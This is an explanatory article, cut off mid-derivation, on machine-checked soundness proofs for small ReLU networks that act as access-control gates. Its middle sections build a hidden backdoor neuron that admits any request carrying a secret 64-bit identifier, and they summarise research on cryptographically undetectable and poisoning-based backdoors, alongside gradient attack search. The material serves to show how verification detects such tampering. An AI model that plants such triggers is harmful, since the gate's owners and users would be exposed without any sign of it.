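# Machine-checked soundness proofs for small neural networks that make security decisions

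## What is a neural decision function, and what does it mean to prove it sound?

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by constants, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear step, and repeats the process. The best-known networks have billions of constants and produce text or images. A much smaller network can take a short vector that describes a request (who is asking, for what, and under which conditions) and return one of a few answers, such as allow or deny. Such a network is a neural decision function once its constants are fixed. It is then a mathematical object, like a polynomial, and one can state theorems about it and try to prove them.

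Researchers have for some years applied neural decision functions to access control, which determines who may do what in a computer system. *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (2022) presented a prototype in which a neural network learned to make these decisions from metadata, sparing administrators much of the work of writing rules. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) describe learned components as increasingly common in the decision path. They write that the standard precaution is a shield, a small program that runs after the network and refuses certain requests regardless of the network's output.

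A proof about the network would go further, since it would establish that the network itself never allows what the security policy forbids. Certification is another reason to want such a proof. Brucker and Stell (2026) point out in *Formalizing Neural Networks* that standards such as the Common Criteria for security products require a formal mathematical specification at their highest assurance levels, and that existing certification tools rely on human-readable program code, which a trained network does not have.

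### From one linear rule to a hidden layer

The simplest decision function is a single linear rule that allows an input if w·x + b > 0. Here x is the input vector, w is a vector of constants of the same length (the weights), b is a constant (the bias), and w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … over all entries. The rule divides the input space with a flat boundary and allows everything on one side.

A network gets past flat boundaries by inserting a nonlinear step. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron computes one weighted sum, adds its bias and applies ReLU. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and the layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers. If the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and the vector bᵢ holds its biases, a network with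 k layers computes

h₀ = x,  hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ) for 0 < i < k,  N(x) = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ.

A decision rule turns the numbers in N(x) into a decision. If there is only one output, the rule can be a threshold, such as allowing if the output is above 0. If there is one output per possible answer, the usual rule is argmax, which picks the answer with the largest output. For two answers, argmax is equivalent to subtracting the deny output from the allow output and checking the sign. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the same subtraction to turn questions about argmax into questions about signs.

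The decision function also needs a rule for ties. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, assumes that ties don't occur, which is harmless in a textbook but riskier in a system that controls access. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, breaks ties in favour of the smallest index, so that every input has a definite answer. Under that convention, a careful designer lists deny first so that a tie results in denial. The strict inequality in "above 0" has the same effect.

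### A gate with two hidden neurons

Consider a gate whose requests have three features. The role level r of the user and the sensitivity s of the resource are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and the flag t is 1 if the user has presented a second authentication factor and 0 otherwise. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible requests. The policy permits a request if r ≥ s and t = 1, and only then. The network has one hidden layer with two neurons:

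h₁ = ReLU(s − r)
h₂ = ReLU(1 − t)
y = 1/2 − h₁ − h₂, and the gate allows the request if y > 0.

The neuron h₁ measures by how much the sensitivity exceeds the role, and h₂ is 1 when the second factor is missing. The output starts from a credit of one half, and on whole-number inputs any violation costs at least 1, which is more than the credit. (Anyone who dislikes the fraction can double everything: 1 − 2h₁ − 2h₂ has the same sign and only whole-number constants.) Three requests worked by hand:

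| Request | h₁ | h₂ | y | Gate | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2, s = 1, t = 1 | ReLU(−1) = 0 | ReLU(0) = 0 | 1/2 | allow | permits |
| r = 1, s = 3, t = 1 | ReLU(2) = 2 | ReLU(0) = 0 | −3/2 | deny | forbids |
| r = 3, s = 0, t = 0 | ReLU(−3) = 0 | ReLU(1) = 1 | −1/2 | deny | forbids |

The request with r = 3 and no second factor shows what ReLU is for. Without it, the score would be 1/2 − (−3) − 1 = 5/2, and the gate would let the user in because surplus seniority would make up for the missing factor. ReLU replaces the −3 with 0, so the score is −1/2 and the gate denies the request.

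A single linear rule also gets all 32 requests right: allow if r − s + 4t − 7/2 > 0. It works only because the weight of 4 on the second factor is greater than the most by which role can exceed sensitivity, which is 3. If an administrator adds role level 4, the rule gives a level-4 user access to a level-0 resource with no second factor (4 − 0 + 0 − 7/2 = 1/2), while the network with the hidden layer needs no change. Different linear weights would only postpone the problem. The weight on r must be positive, since raising r from 0 to 1 has to turn a denial into a permission when s = 1 and t = 1, and with any positive weight, a high enough role level makes up for the missing second factor.

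### Writing a rule into the weights

The weights of the gate above come directly from the policy, without training. This approach extends well beyond this example. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), large language models write all the weights of small control networks as plain numbers. A program called a model checker then computes whether the resulting behaviour meets a stated requirement. The method relies on two exact constructions.

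For a feature f that takes only whole-number values and a whole-number constant c, two ReLU neurons make a step function:

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c) = 1 if f ≥ c, and 0 otherwise.

At f = c − 1 both terms are zero. At f = c the left term is 1 and the right term is still 0. Beyond that the two terms grow together and their difference stays at 1. Given m values g₁, …, gₘ that are each 0 or 1, one more neuron computes whether all of them hold:

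ReLU(g₁ + … + gₘ − (m − 1)).

If every value is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is m − (m − 1) = 1, and if any value is 0, the sum is 0 or less. A rule such as "f₁ ≥ 3 and f₂ ≥ 2" therefore takes four neurons in one layer and one in the next. Wurm gives the matching "or" as ReLU(S) − ReLU(S − 1), where S is the sum of the 0-or-1 values. The result is 1 when at least one value is 1. "And", "or" and negation are enough to build any finite set of yes-or-no rules into a ReLU network.

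Following the recipe exactly gives a slightly larger gate than the one above. The step ReLU(r − s + 1) − ReLU(r − s) is 1 exactly when r ≥ s, the flag t is already 0 or 1, and a neuron in a second hidden layer combines the two. The running example needs only one hidden layer because it adds up violations, and their sum is zero only when there are none, so no separate "and" of the conditions is necessary.

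A hand-written network can still be wrong. Gross notes that a language model may misjudge the task or write wrong weights, and that the writing process doesn't include a check for these errors. A trained network offers even less reason for confidence. In both cases, someone has to state what the network must never do and then prove that it never does it.

### Soundness of the gate, and soundness of the tool that checks it

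For the example, the statement is:

for all r and s in {0, 1, 2, 3} and all t in {0, 1}, if y > 0 then r ≥ s and t = 1.

A decision function satisfies *policy soundness* if it allows an input only when the policy permits it. In Albarghouthi's textbook, all such properties have the form "for any input that meets a precondition, the output meets a postcondition". A *counterexample* is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition, and a single one refutes the claim.

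Checking all 32 inputs would prove the network sound, but a short argument works for any number of levels. Suppose y > 0. Then h₁ + h₂ < 1/2, and since neither term can be negative, each is below 1/2. So s − r < 1/2, and since s − r is a whole number, r ≥ s. Similarly, 1 − t < 1/2, so t = 1.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a gate that denies every request never allows one that the policy forbids. Researchers in runtime enforcement, the study of programs that police other programs while they run, met this problem long ago. According to *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015), the most widely used definition of enforcing a security property requires both soundness and *transparency*, which means that behaviour that already respects the property passes through in equivalent form. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) gives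 an example of a sound monitor that blocks a well-behaved system for ever. For an access gate, transparency becomes usefulness, which means that the gate should allow requests that the policy permits. The gate in the running example is also useful in this sense, because ten of the 32 requests have r ≥ s and t = 1, and it allows all ten.

Sarghaleh and Hazrati found the same problem when they audited lists of requests that a shield should always refuse. They call such a list sound if the policy denies everything on it. This definition guards against wrongful refusals, the reverse of what policy soundness guards against, but it has the same logical form and therefore the same loophole. Twelve of the clauses that language models had drafted covered no requests and passed the soundness check for that reason alone. The researchers added a separate check that each clause covers at least one request.

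"Sound" has another established meaning that can be confused with policy soundness. A *verifier* is a program that takes a network and a property and answers true, false or unknown. Szász and colleagues define a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. *Verifier soundness* is therefore a property of the tool, while policy soundness is a property of the gate. Neither implies the other, since a sound verifier can correctly report that a gate is flawed, and an unsound verifier can report that a sound gate is sound without a valid basis.

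Many fast verifiers give up completeness. Suppose r and s can each lie anywhere between 0 and 3, and the claim is that the running gate denies every request with s − r ≥ 1/2. This is true, because h₁ is then at least 1/2 and y is at most 0. But a crude verifier that uses only the range of each input, and ignores the constraint linking r and s, finds that s − r lies between −3 and 3, that h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and that y might be as high as 1/2, so it has to answer "unknown". *FAME* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the computed bounds enclose the true values, so a positive answer is trustworthy, but the bounds can be too loose to settle a property that does hold. A method can also be complete but unsound, such as a heuristic search that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample. Szász and colleagues observe that such a search is complete because it will find no counterexample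 when none exists.

### The same gate on other inputs

The short proof above assumes that s − r is a whole number, and the theorem is false without that assumption. For example, when r = 1, s = 1.2 and t = 1, the policy forbids the request because the resource is more sensitive than the role allows. But the network computes h₁ = 0.2 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.3, and the gate allows the request.

Only weaker guarantees hold for real-number inputs. The gate denies every request with s − r ≥ 1/2. No stronger guarantee about role and sensitivity is provable, because when t = 1 the gate allows every request in which s exceeds r by less than 1/2. The gate also denies every request with t ≤ 1/2, but it would accept a second-factor flag of 0.6 from a user with enough seniority. The original claim still fails if the policy is applied to the inputs rounded to the nearest whole numbers. For example, r = 1.4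 and s = 1.6 round to 1 and 2, which the policy forbids, but the gate allows the request because s − r is only 0.2.

Retuning the weights cannot fix this. A ReLU network is continuous, so if y is above 0 at some input, it is also above 0 at every input close enough to it. But the policy requires t = 1 exactly, so every permitted request has forbidden requests arbitrarily close to it, with t just below 1. On real inputs, a network that allows when y > 0 can therefore be sound for this policy only by denying everything. Allowing when −h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 instead would match the policy exactly for real r and s and for t between 0 and 1, but every permitted request would then lie on the boundary, with no margin for arithmetic error.

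A designer can account for fractional inputs in advance, as Wurm does. In his networks, the unit that represents a yes-or-no feature being true outputs 0 until its input passes one half, then rises to 1. A fractional input therefore never satisfies more of the encoded clauses than the 0-or-1 input it rounds to.

The set of inputs that a theorem covers is therefore part of the theorem. For the running gate, the theorem is useful only if something guarantees that r, s and t are whole numbers in their ranges. The *encoder*, which turns an actual request into the network's input vector, has to provide that guarantee. Separately, Szász and colleagues prove that in ordinary floating-point deployments, the machine's arithmetic need not match the arithmetic in the theorem.

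### What a machine check adds

A proof about a network with a few hundred neurons may split into thousands of cases, too many for anyone to read carefully. A *proof assistant* is a program that lets users write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. A small component called the kernel then checks each step against the rules of the logic. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the most relevant proof assistants here.

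The kernel is deliberately small. It is surrounded by a lot of automation that searches for proofs, but that automation doesn't need to be correct. According to Lean's language reference, every automated tactic must produce a complete proof term, which the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass. The same protection applies to proofs written by an AI system or a stranger.

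What the kernel checks is a *formal statement*, and for the running gate, in the doubled version with whole-number constants, it can look like this in Lean:

```
theorem gate_sound (r s t : ℤ) (ht : t = 0 ∨ t = 1) :
    0 < 1 - 2 * max 0 (s - r) - 2 * max 0 (1 - t) → s ≤ r ∧ t = 1
```

The symbol ℤ stands for the integers, and `ht` is the assumption that t is 0 or 1. The statement is false without `ht`, since t = 2 with r = s = 0 passes the gate but violates the conclusion. It is also false if r and s can be any real numbers, since s could then be 1.2.

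Experts make mistakes of this kind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about doing mathematics in Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it. A statement can also be true but not the one that needed proving. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and by the post's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. This second failure is more worrying for a security gate, because the proof passes Lean's check even though it proves the wrong property.

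A machine check also lets us write down the *trusted base*, which is everything that nobody has proved but that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the real system. In Lean, a single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, including the one that marks an unfinished proof. Lean's language reference describes a stricter procedure for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and a tool called comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement. According to the reference, the user must still trust the logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its sandbox, and that the statement contains no human error.

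The kernel's code is on that list because a bug in it can let a false proof through. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers, that Lean's kernel accepted. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report. An independently written kernel, in a version about a week old, had accepted the same file because of an unrelated bug. Only code that sends declarations straight to the kernel could trigger the Lean bug, so it posed little risk to an honest proof about a small gate, but more to someone who accepts proofs from strangers or AI agents.

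The response has made this part of the base considerably more trustworthy. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that every development it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes in its own logic. The checker still depends on the consistency of that set theory and on the compiler and runtime that turn it into a working program. Breitner, who created con-leche, recommends in *Riemann con leche* (2026) running several independent checkers anyway, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

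For a gate, the larger gap is between the function in the theorem and the compiled program. A Lean theorem about a function requires trust only in the kernel, but *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out that extending the theorem to the compiled program's behaviour also requires trust in the compiler.

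## What does testing leave unproved?

Testing can amount to a proof. The gate in the running example has 32 possible requests, and the policy forbids 22 of them. Testing those 22 and getting a denial each time proves policy soundness case by case. Testing can't provide this proof when there are too many inputs to check them all.

### Running every input

*Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies enumeration to networks that advise aircraft how to avoid a collision. The networks read a distance, two angles and two speeds, which all vary continuously, so the possible inputs cannot be listed directly. Jia and Rinard added a step that rounds each measurement to the nearest point on a fixed grid, which leaves 860,672 possible inputs. Their larger network, with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons, ran on all of them in 0.87 seconds. Only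 60 grid points meet the precondition of one standard safety property, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a verifier that analyzes whole ranges of inputs, took 171 seconds for the same property. If the enumeration runs on the deployed implementation, or on an accurate simulation of it, the result also covers the machine's rounding errors.

Another machine might add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a condition under which the order cannot matter. The terms that a neuron adds can be written as whole-number multiples of a small enough power of two. If their absolute values never total more than 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) of these units, for any neuron and any input, then standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic computes the network without rounding error. In the doubled version of the running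 gate, the largest such total is 1 + 2·3 + 2·1 = 9. Running the 32 requests once therefore shows how the gate behaves under every order of addition, though not on hardware that switches to 16-bit numbers to save time.

Each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of possible requests. Suppose every request also carries a 64-bit identifier, which the policy ignores. There are then 32 × 2⁶⁴ possible requests, and testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 19,000 years.

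Sometimes a network's structure makes it possible to cover a huge number of inputs by checking only a few cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that a network for the Luhn checksum, the rule that catches typing errors in card numbers, is right on all 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits. The proof took a tenth of a second because the hidden neurons depend on the digits only through one total, which has only 145 possible values. They attribute such speed to the small, simple weights of their networks, which a language model wrote from a specification. Training doesn't guarantee such weights, so most testers can check only a sample of inputs.

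### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose a gate is wrong on a fraction p of requests, and a tester draws n requests independently from the same distribution. All n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who report no complications.

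Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million tests without a failure. To support a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours, a system would have to run for 3 billion hours without failing, which is more than 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that such software needs.

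The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 30 new specifications to fresh sessions of a language model, and all 30 of the resulting networks passed scoring rules the researchers had set in advance. If the trials were independent, this result would put the model's success rate at 90.5% or more, with 95% confidence. But the specifications came from only four families, such as calendars and tax schedules, and the researchers consider it safer to use the limits for each family. For calendars, five passes out of five support a success rate of only about 55% or more.

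Rare errors are easy to miss even in a large sample. In another experiment, the same researchers changed single weights in four correct networks and tested each altered network on 20,000 random inputs. The tests missed 42 of the 567 changes that made a network wrong somewhere. Of those 42, 29 were in a network that chooses routes for internet addresses, where one rule may apply to a tiny part of the address space. Access policies contain many such rules, such as an exception for a single resource. Differential testing, which the developers of the policy language Cedar use to compare two implementations on random inputs, has the same limit.

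Testing a sample also gives little evidence about inputs unlike those in it. A network that computes shortest paths passed every test on graphs of up to 200 nodes, but it is wrong at every distance above 4,096, where its output stops rising.

Conformal methods offer a guarantee that sounds stronger because it holds for any network, however badly trained. For example, a gate can score 999 randomly chosen forbidden requests and then allow only requests that score above the tenth-highest of those scores. The next forbidden request from the same source is equally likely to land at any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has at most a 1% chance of getting through. This guarantee is a theorem about an average over random draws. It doesn't identify which requests get through, and it no longer applies if the source of requests changes.

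*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that, instead of sampling, computes approximate statistics of each layer's values from those of the layer before. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer, which is useful for security. But its error guarantee is an average over random weights, so its estimate for a particular gate does not bound that gate's failures.

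### High accuracy and broken requirements

A network's accuracy can improve while the property that matters gets worse. Dennis Gross found a case of this in his experiments with language models that write the weights of policy networks, which choose an action in each state of a small simulated world. After writing a network, the language model could revise it using a dataset of optimal actions. A model checker called Storm then explored every state the network's decisions could lead to and computed the probability of meeting a stated requirement. If the probability was too low, the language model received the result and tried again.

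The main experiment had 18 runs, three for each combination of two language models and three worlds. In every run, the first network reached the best probability that any policy could achieve. Two of these networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states, but their mistakes did not affect the outcome.

Six further runs added a safety requirement. A taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Revising the network on the dataset raised that figure to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. Accuracy weights every state equally, including states the taxi never visits, while a few bad decisions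 along its route are enough to break the requirement.

Storm's result is limited too, because it covers only the world in the formal description (at most 16,496 states) and only the stated requirement. As an example of the second limit, of six networks that completed two taxi jobs with certainty, two never completed a third.

One can also prove a statement about accuracy itself. Jason Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, did so for 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The researchers compared proofs by how much computation they take and how much accuracy they guarantee:

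| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on a lemma about this architecture, which says that the model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences built from the same numbers. These simpler sequences have at most three distinct numbers, so the number of cases grows with 64³ instead of 64⁴. The sub-cubic proof also uses an explanation of how the trained models work, namely that they attend most to the largest number and copy it. It replaces some large matrices with simple approximations based on this explanation and assumes the worst about whatever they leave out. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee for the same amount of computation. But when the researchers approximated several matrices separately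 before multiplying them, the worst-case errors compounded until the guarantee was worthless.

Even 95.3% is far too low for a gate, because it leaves room for errors on almost 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and an attacker needs only one. The technique may still be useful for soundness, because the lemma concerns individual inputs and could in principle cover all the forbidden ones. The main obstacle is the labour of writing a new proof strategy for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this by building the proof from a second network trained to break the first one's internal values into simpler features. So far, this gives a meaningful bound for single layers of a small language model but not for a whole model.

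### When an attacker chooses the input

All the sampling results above describe requests that arrive at random. An attacker sends the request that works.

Suppose the person who builds the running gate adds a third hidden neuron. Let m be the number of bits in the 64-bit identifier that match a secret pattern, and let

h₃ = ReLU(m − 63)
y = 1/2 − h₁ − h₂ + 5h₃.

This is the "and" construction from the previous section, so h₃ is 1 if all 64 bits match and 0 otherwise. Since h₁ + h₂ is never more than 4, a request with the secret pattern always gets in. For a user with role 0, no second factor and a resource of sensitivity 3, exactly one identifier out of 2⁶⁴ opens the gate. A test of a billion random identifiers would have about a 5 in 10¹¹ chance of including it. If all billion tests passed, the tester could correctly report a failure rate below 3 in a billion for random identifiers, but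 that rate would be irrelevant because the builder can use the secret pattern every time.

Attack search uses the network's weights to guide the search for bad inputs, rather than choosing them at random. The standard method, projected gradient descent, starts from a forbidden input and computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each feature would affect the score. It then takes a step in the direction that makes the gate more likely to allow the request. If the step leaves the set of inputs under test, the method moves to the nearest point in that set, a move called projection. It repeats this process many times, usually from many starting points.

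On the original gate, the inputs r = 1, s = 3 and t = 1 give a score of y = −3/2. Raising r or lowering s increases the score. Doing both twice, in steps of 0.4, gives r = 1.8, s = 2.2 and y = 0.1, so the gate allows the request even though s is still greater than r. This counterexample disproves soundness on real-number inputs but not the theorem, which covers only whole numbers.

Failing to find a counterexample by gradient search does not prove that none exists. In the gate with the secret pattern, h₃ is 0 at every identifier with at least one wrong bit, and from a typical starting point it stays at 0 after any small change. The gradient therefore contains no information about the pattern and cannot guide the search toward it.

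Reading the weights would expose this particular trick immediately. The weights into h₃ are positive where the secret has a 1 and negative where it has a 0.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A more careful builder can hide a backdoor much better. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a client who pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as one that approves loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any input by altering that input slightly. The researchers prove that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses, each under different assumptions.

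One method can plant a backdoor in any classifier, assuming only that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored classifier checks each input for a hidden signature, which an attacker adds by altering the input. Someone who can query the original and backdoored classifiers, but cannot look inside them, has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ. Seeing backdoored inputs doesn't help someone without the signing key create new ones.

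The other result holds even if the client has all the weights and the training data. It applies to specific training methods that begin with random features, including one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. The firm follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. For the ReLU construction, the problem is to find a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a random graph.

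*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of secrecy depends on how the attacker inserts the backdoor. If the attacker's secret can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples of triggers can run the same training procedure and recover the trigger rule. This result does not apply to the backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, because its secret enters through the random numbers. The labelled examples may also be hard for a defender to get.

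Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem rules out any efficient test that tells backdoored networks from honest ones produced by the same training method. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network as robust, so an efficient one that often certified the honest networks would be such a test. An efficient sound verifier must therefore fail to certify almost all the honest networks too. Wurm also has a worst-case result on the difficulty of detecting triggers, but neither result implies the other.

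A proof about a small gate is still possible. The theorem concerns efficient algorithms as networks grow, but a client can test a gate with 32 inputs on every possible input, whoever built it. The theorem also assumes that the client must judge a finished network without help. A client can instead require the builder to supply a proof along with the weights. Even a dishonest builder cannot prove a false statement, and an honest builder can make the proof feasible by choosing a network with a suitable structure.

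## How can a property of a small fixed network be proved today?

To prove that a gate denies every request in a set, a verifier must show that the highest score y the network reaches on that set is 0 or less. Verifiers compute either this maximum or an upper bound, a number that the score never exceeds. A rough upper bound is quick to compute and often sufficient, while the exact maximum can take exponentially long to find.

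### The linear case

The maximum of a linear rule's score w·x + b is easy to find if each feature's lower and upper limits don't depend on the other features. Such a set of inputs is called a *box*. A feature with a positive weight contributes most at its upper limit and one with a negative weight at its lower limit, so one pass over the features gives the exact maximum. The linear rule from the first section allows a request if r − s + 4t − 7/2 > 0. Among requests without a second factor, its score is highest at r = 3 and s = 0, where it is −1/2, so the rule denies all of these requests.

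Forbidden requests don't always form a box. When the second factor is present, the policy forbids the whole-number requests with s − r ≥ 1, a condition that depends on both features. The smallest box that contains these requests has r between 0 and 2 and s between 1 and 3. The score can reach 3/2 on that box, so bounding the score over the whole box doesn't prove the property.

A *polytope* is a set defined by linear inequalities. *Linear programming* finds the exact maximum of a linear function over a polytope in polynomial time. In this example, adding r − s ≤ −1 to four times t ≤ 1 gives r − s + 4t ≤ 3, so the score is at most −1/2. A linear programming solver returns the maximum, an input that attains it, and multipliers like the 1 and 4 used here. Anyone can check the bound by multiplying the inequalities by these numbers and adding them up.

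### Why ReLU networks are harder

A ReLU neuron is on when it passes its input through unchanged and off when it outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is fixed, the network is a linear function. The inputs that produce those states form a polytope, so one linear program finds the maximum over it. The gate in the running example has two neurons and so four combinations of states, but a network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰.

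Many combinations of neuron states never occur. In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron switches at a flat boundary in the input space, and n flat boundaries divide a space of d dimensions into at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) pieces, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 100 neurons and three input features, there are at most 166,751 pieces, compared with about 10³⁰ combinations of states. A proof can therefore be feasible for a network with many neurons if it has few input features.

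With many features, every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, because a ReLU network can encode any formula of propositional logic. Suppose the variables a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and a formula contains the clause "a or b or not c". The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network with one such neuron per clause and an output of 1/2 minus their sum allows exactly the inputs that satisfy the whole formula. Proving that this network denies every input means proving that the formula has no solution. The running gate has the same design, with its two policy conditions in place of the clauses.

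Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so deciding whether a network has a counterexample is too. The opposite question, whether the safety property holds, is *co-NP-complete*. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, calls verification NP-complete, which describes the search for a counterexample. The difference matters because anyone can check a counterexample by running that single input through the network, but a proof that none exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

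The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, uses this encoding as a test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a set of 100 networks that encode random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. The networks accept any real numbers between 0 and 1, so they need two extra neurons per variable to detect fractions. One suitable expression is ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. In July 2026, four tools gave the right answer for all 100 networks, so worst-case hardness doesn't prevent proofs about particular networks of this size.

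### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation for ReLU networks starts with a box of inputs and computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, one layer at a time. Each weighted sum is linear, so the one-pass rule gives its limits. ReLU then turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u), which become the input limits for the next layer. The last step gives limits for the output y.

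Suppose the running gate receives r in [0, 1], s in [2, 3] and t in [0, 1]. Then s − r lies in [1, 3], and so does h₁. The value 1 − t lies in [0, 1], and so does h₂. The output y = 1/2 − h₁ − h₂ therefore lies in [−3.5, −0.5], so the gate denies every request in this box, including the fractional ones.

On the full box, with r and s in [0, 3] and t in [0, 1], y lies in [−3.5, 0.5]. The crude verifier in the first section worked this way, and its upper bound of 0.5 proves nothing about denial. In this case the bound is exact, because the gate scores 0.5 whenever r = s and t = 1, and it should allow those requests. The trouble is that the full box mixes permitted and forbidden requests. Splitting off the forbidden ones fixes it:

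| Box | h₁ | h₂ | Upper bound on y | Whole-number requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0, r and s in [0, 3] | [0, 3] | 1 | −1/2 | 16 |
| t = 1, r = 0, s in [1, 3] | [1, 3] | 0 | −1/2 | 3 |
| t = 1, r = 1, s in [2, 3] | [1, 2] | 0 | −1/2 | 2 |
| t = 1, r = 2, s = 3 | 1 | 0 | −1/2 | 1 |

These four boxes contain all 22 forbidden requests, so four short calculations prove policy soundness. The calculations stay the same if every request also carries the 64-bit identifier that made exhaustive testing infeasible, because a feature with weight zero adds nothing to any limit.

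Interval propagation also detects the backdoored gate from the previous section, which lets in anyone whose identifier matches a secret pattern. The number of matching bits, m, is a linear function of the 64 bits with a maximum of 64, so the neuron h₃ = ReLU(m − 63) can reach 1. For r = 0, s = 3 and t = 0, the upper bound on y is 1/2 − 3 − 1 + 5 = 3/2, so the proof fails. The failure reveals the secret pattern here, because the pattern is the identifier that maximizes m. A better-hidden backdoor would still make the proof fail, but without revealing the pattern.

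Interval propagation can give loose bounds because it treats the neurons in a layer as independent of each other. For whole numbers r and s, the step function from the first section, g = ReLU(r − s + 1) − ReLU(r − s), is 1 if r ≥ s and 0 otherwise. When r and s range over [0, 3], the first term lies in [0, 4] and the second in [0, 3], so interval propagation bounds g within [−3, 4]. The true range is [0, 1], because the two terms rise together.

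This looseness can make a proof fail. The larger version of the gate, built from this step function, has a final neuron ReLU(g + t − 1) and allows a request if that neuron exceeds 1/2. For t = 0, interval propagation gives an upper bound of 3 for the final neuron, although its true value is always 0. Both versions make the same decisions on whole-number requests. But for requests without a second factor, interval propagation over the full range of r and s succeeds only for the simpler version.

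### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind from 2018, encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. Neurons that are always on or always off need no approximation. CROWN starts from the formula for y and works backwards, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on y, it uses the upper line where the neuron has a positive weight and the lower line where the weight is negative. It ends with a linear function of the input features that is never below y, and the linear case gives the maximum of that function.

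For the running gate, suppose that s − r ≥ 1 and t lies in [0, 1]. Both neurons enter y with a minus sign, so an upper bound on y needs lower bounds on h₁ and h₂. The value 1 − t is never negative, so h₂ = 1 − t exactly. For the other neuron, h₁ ≥ α(s − r). This gives

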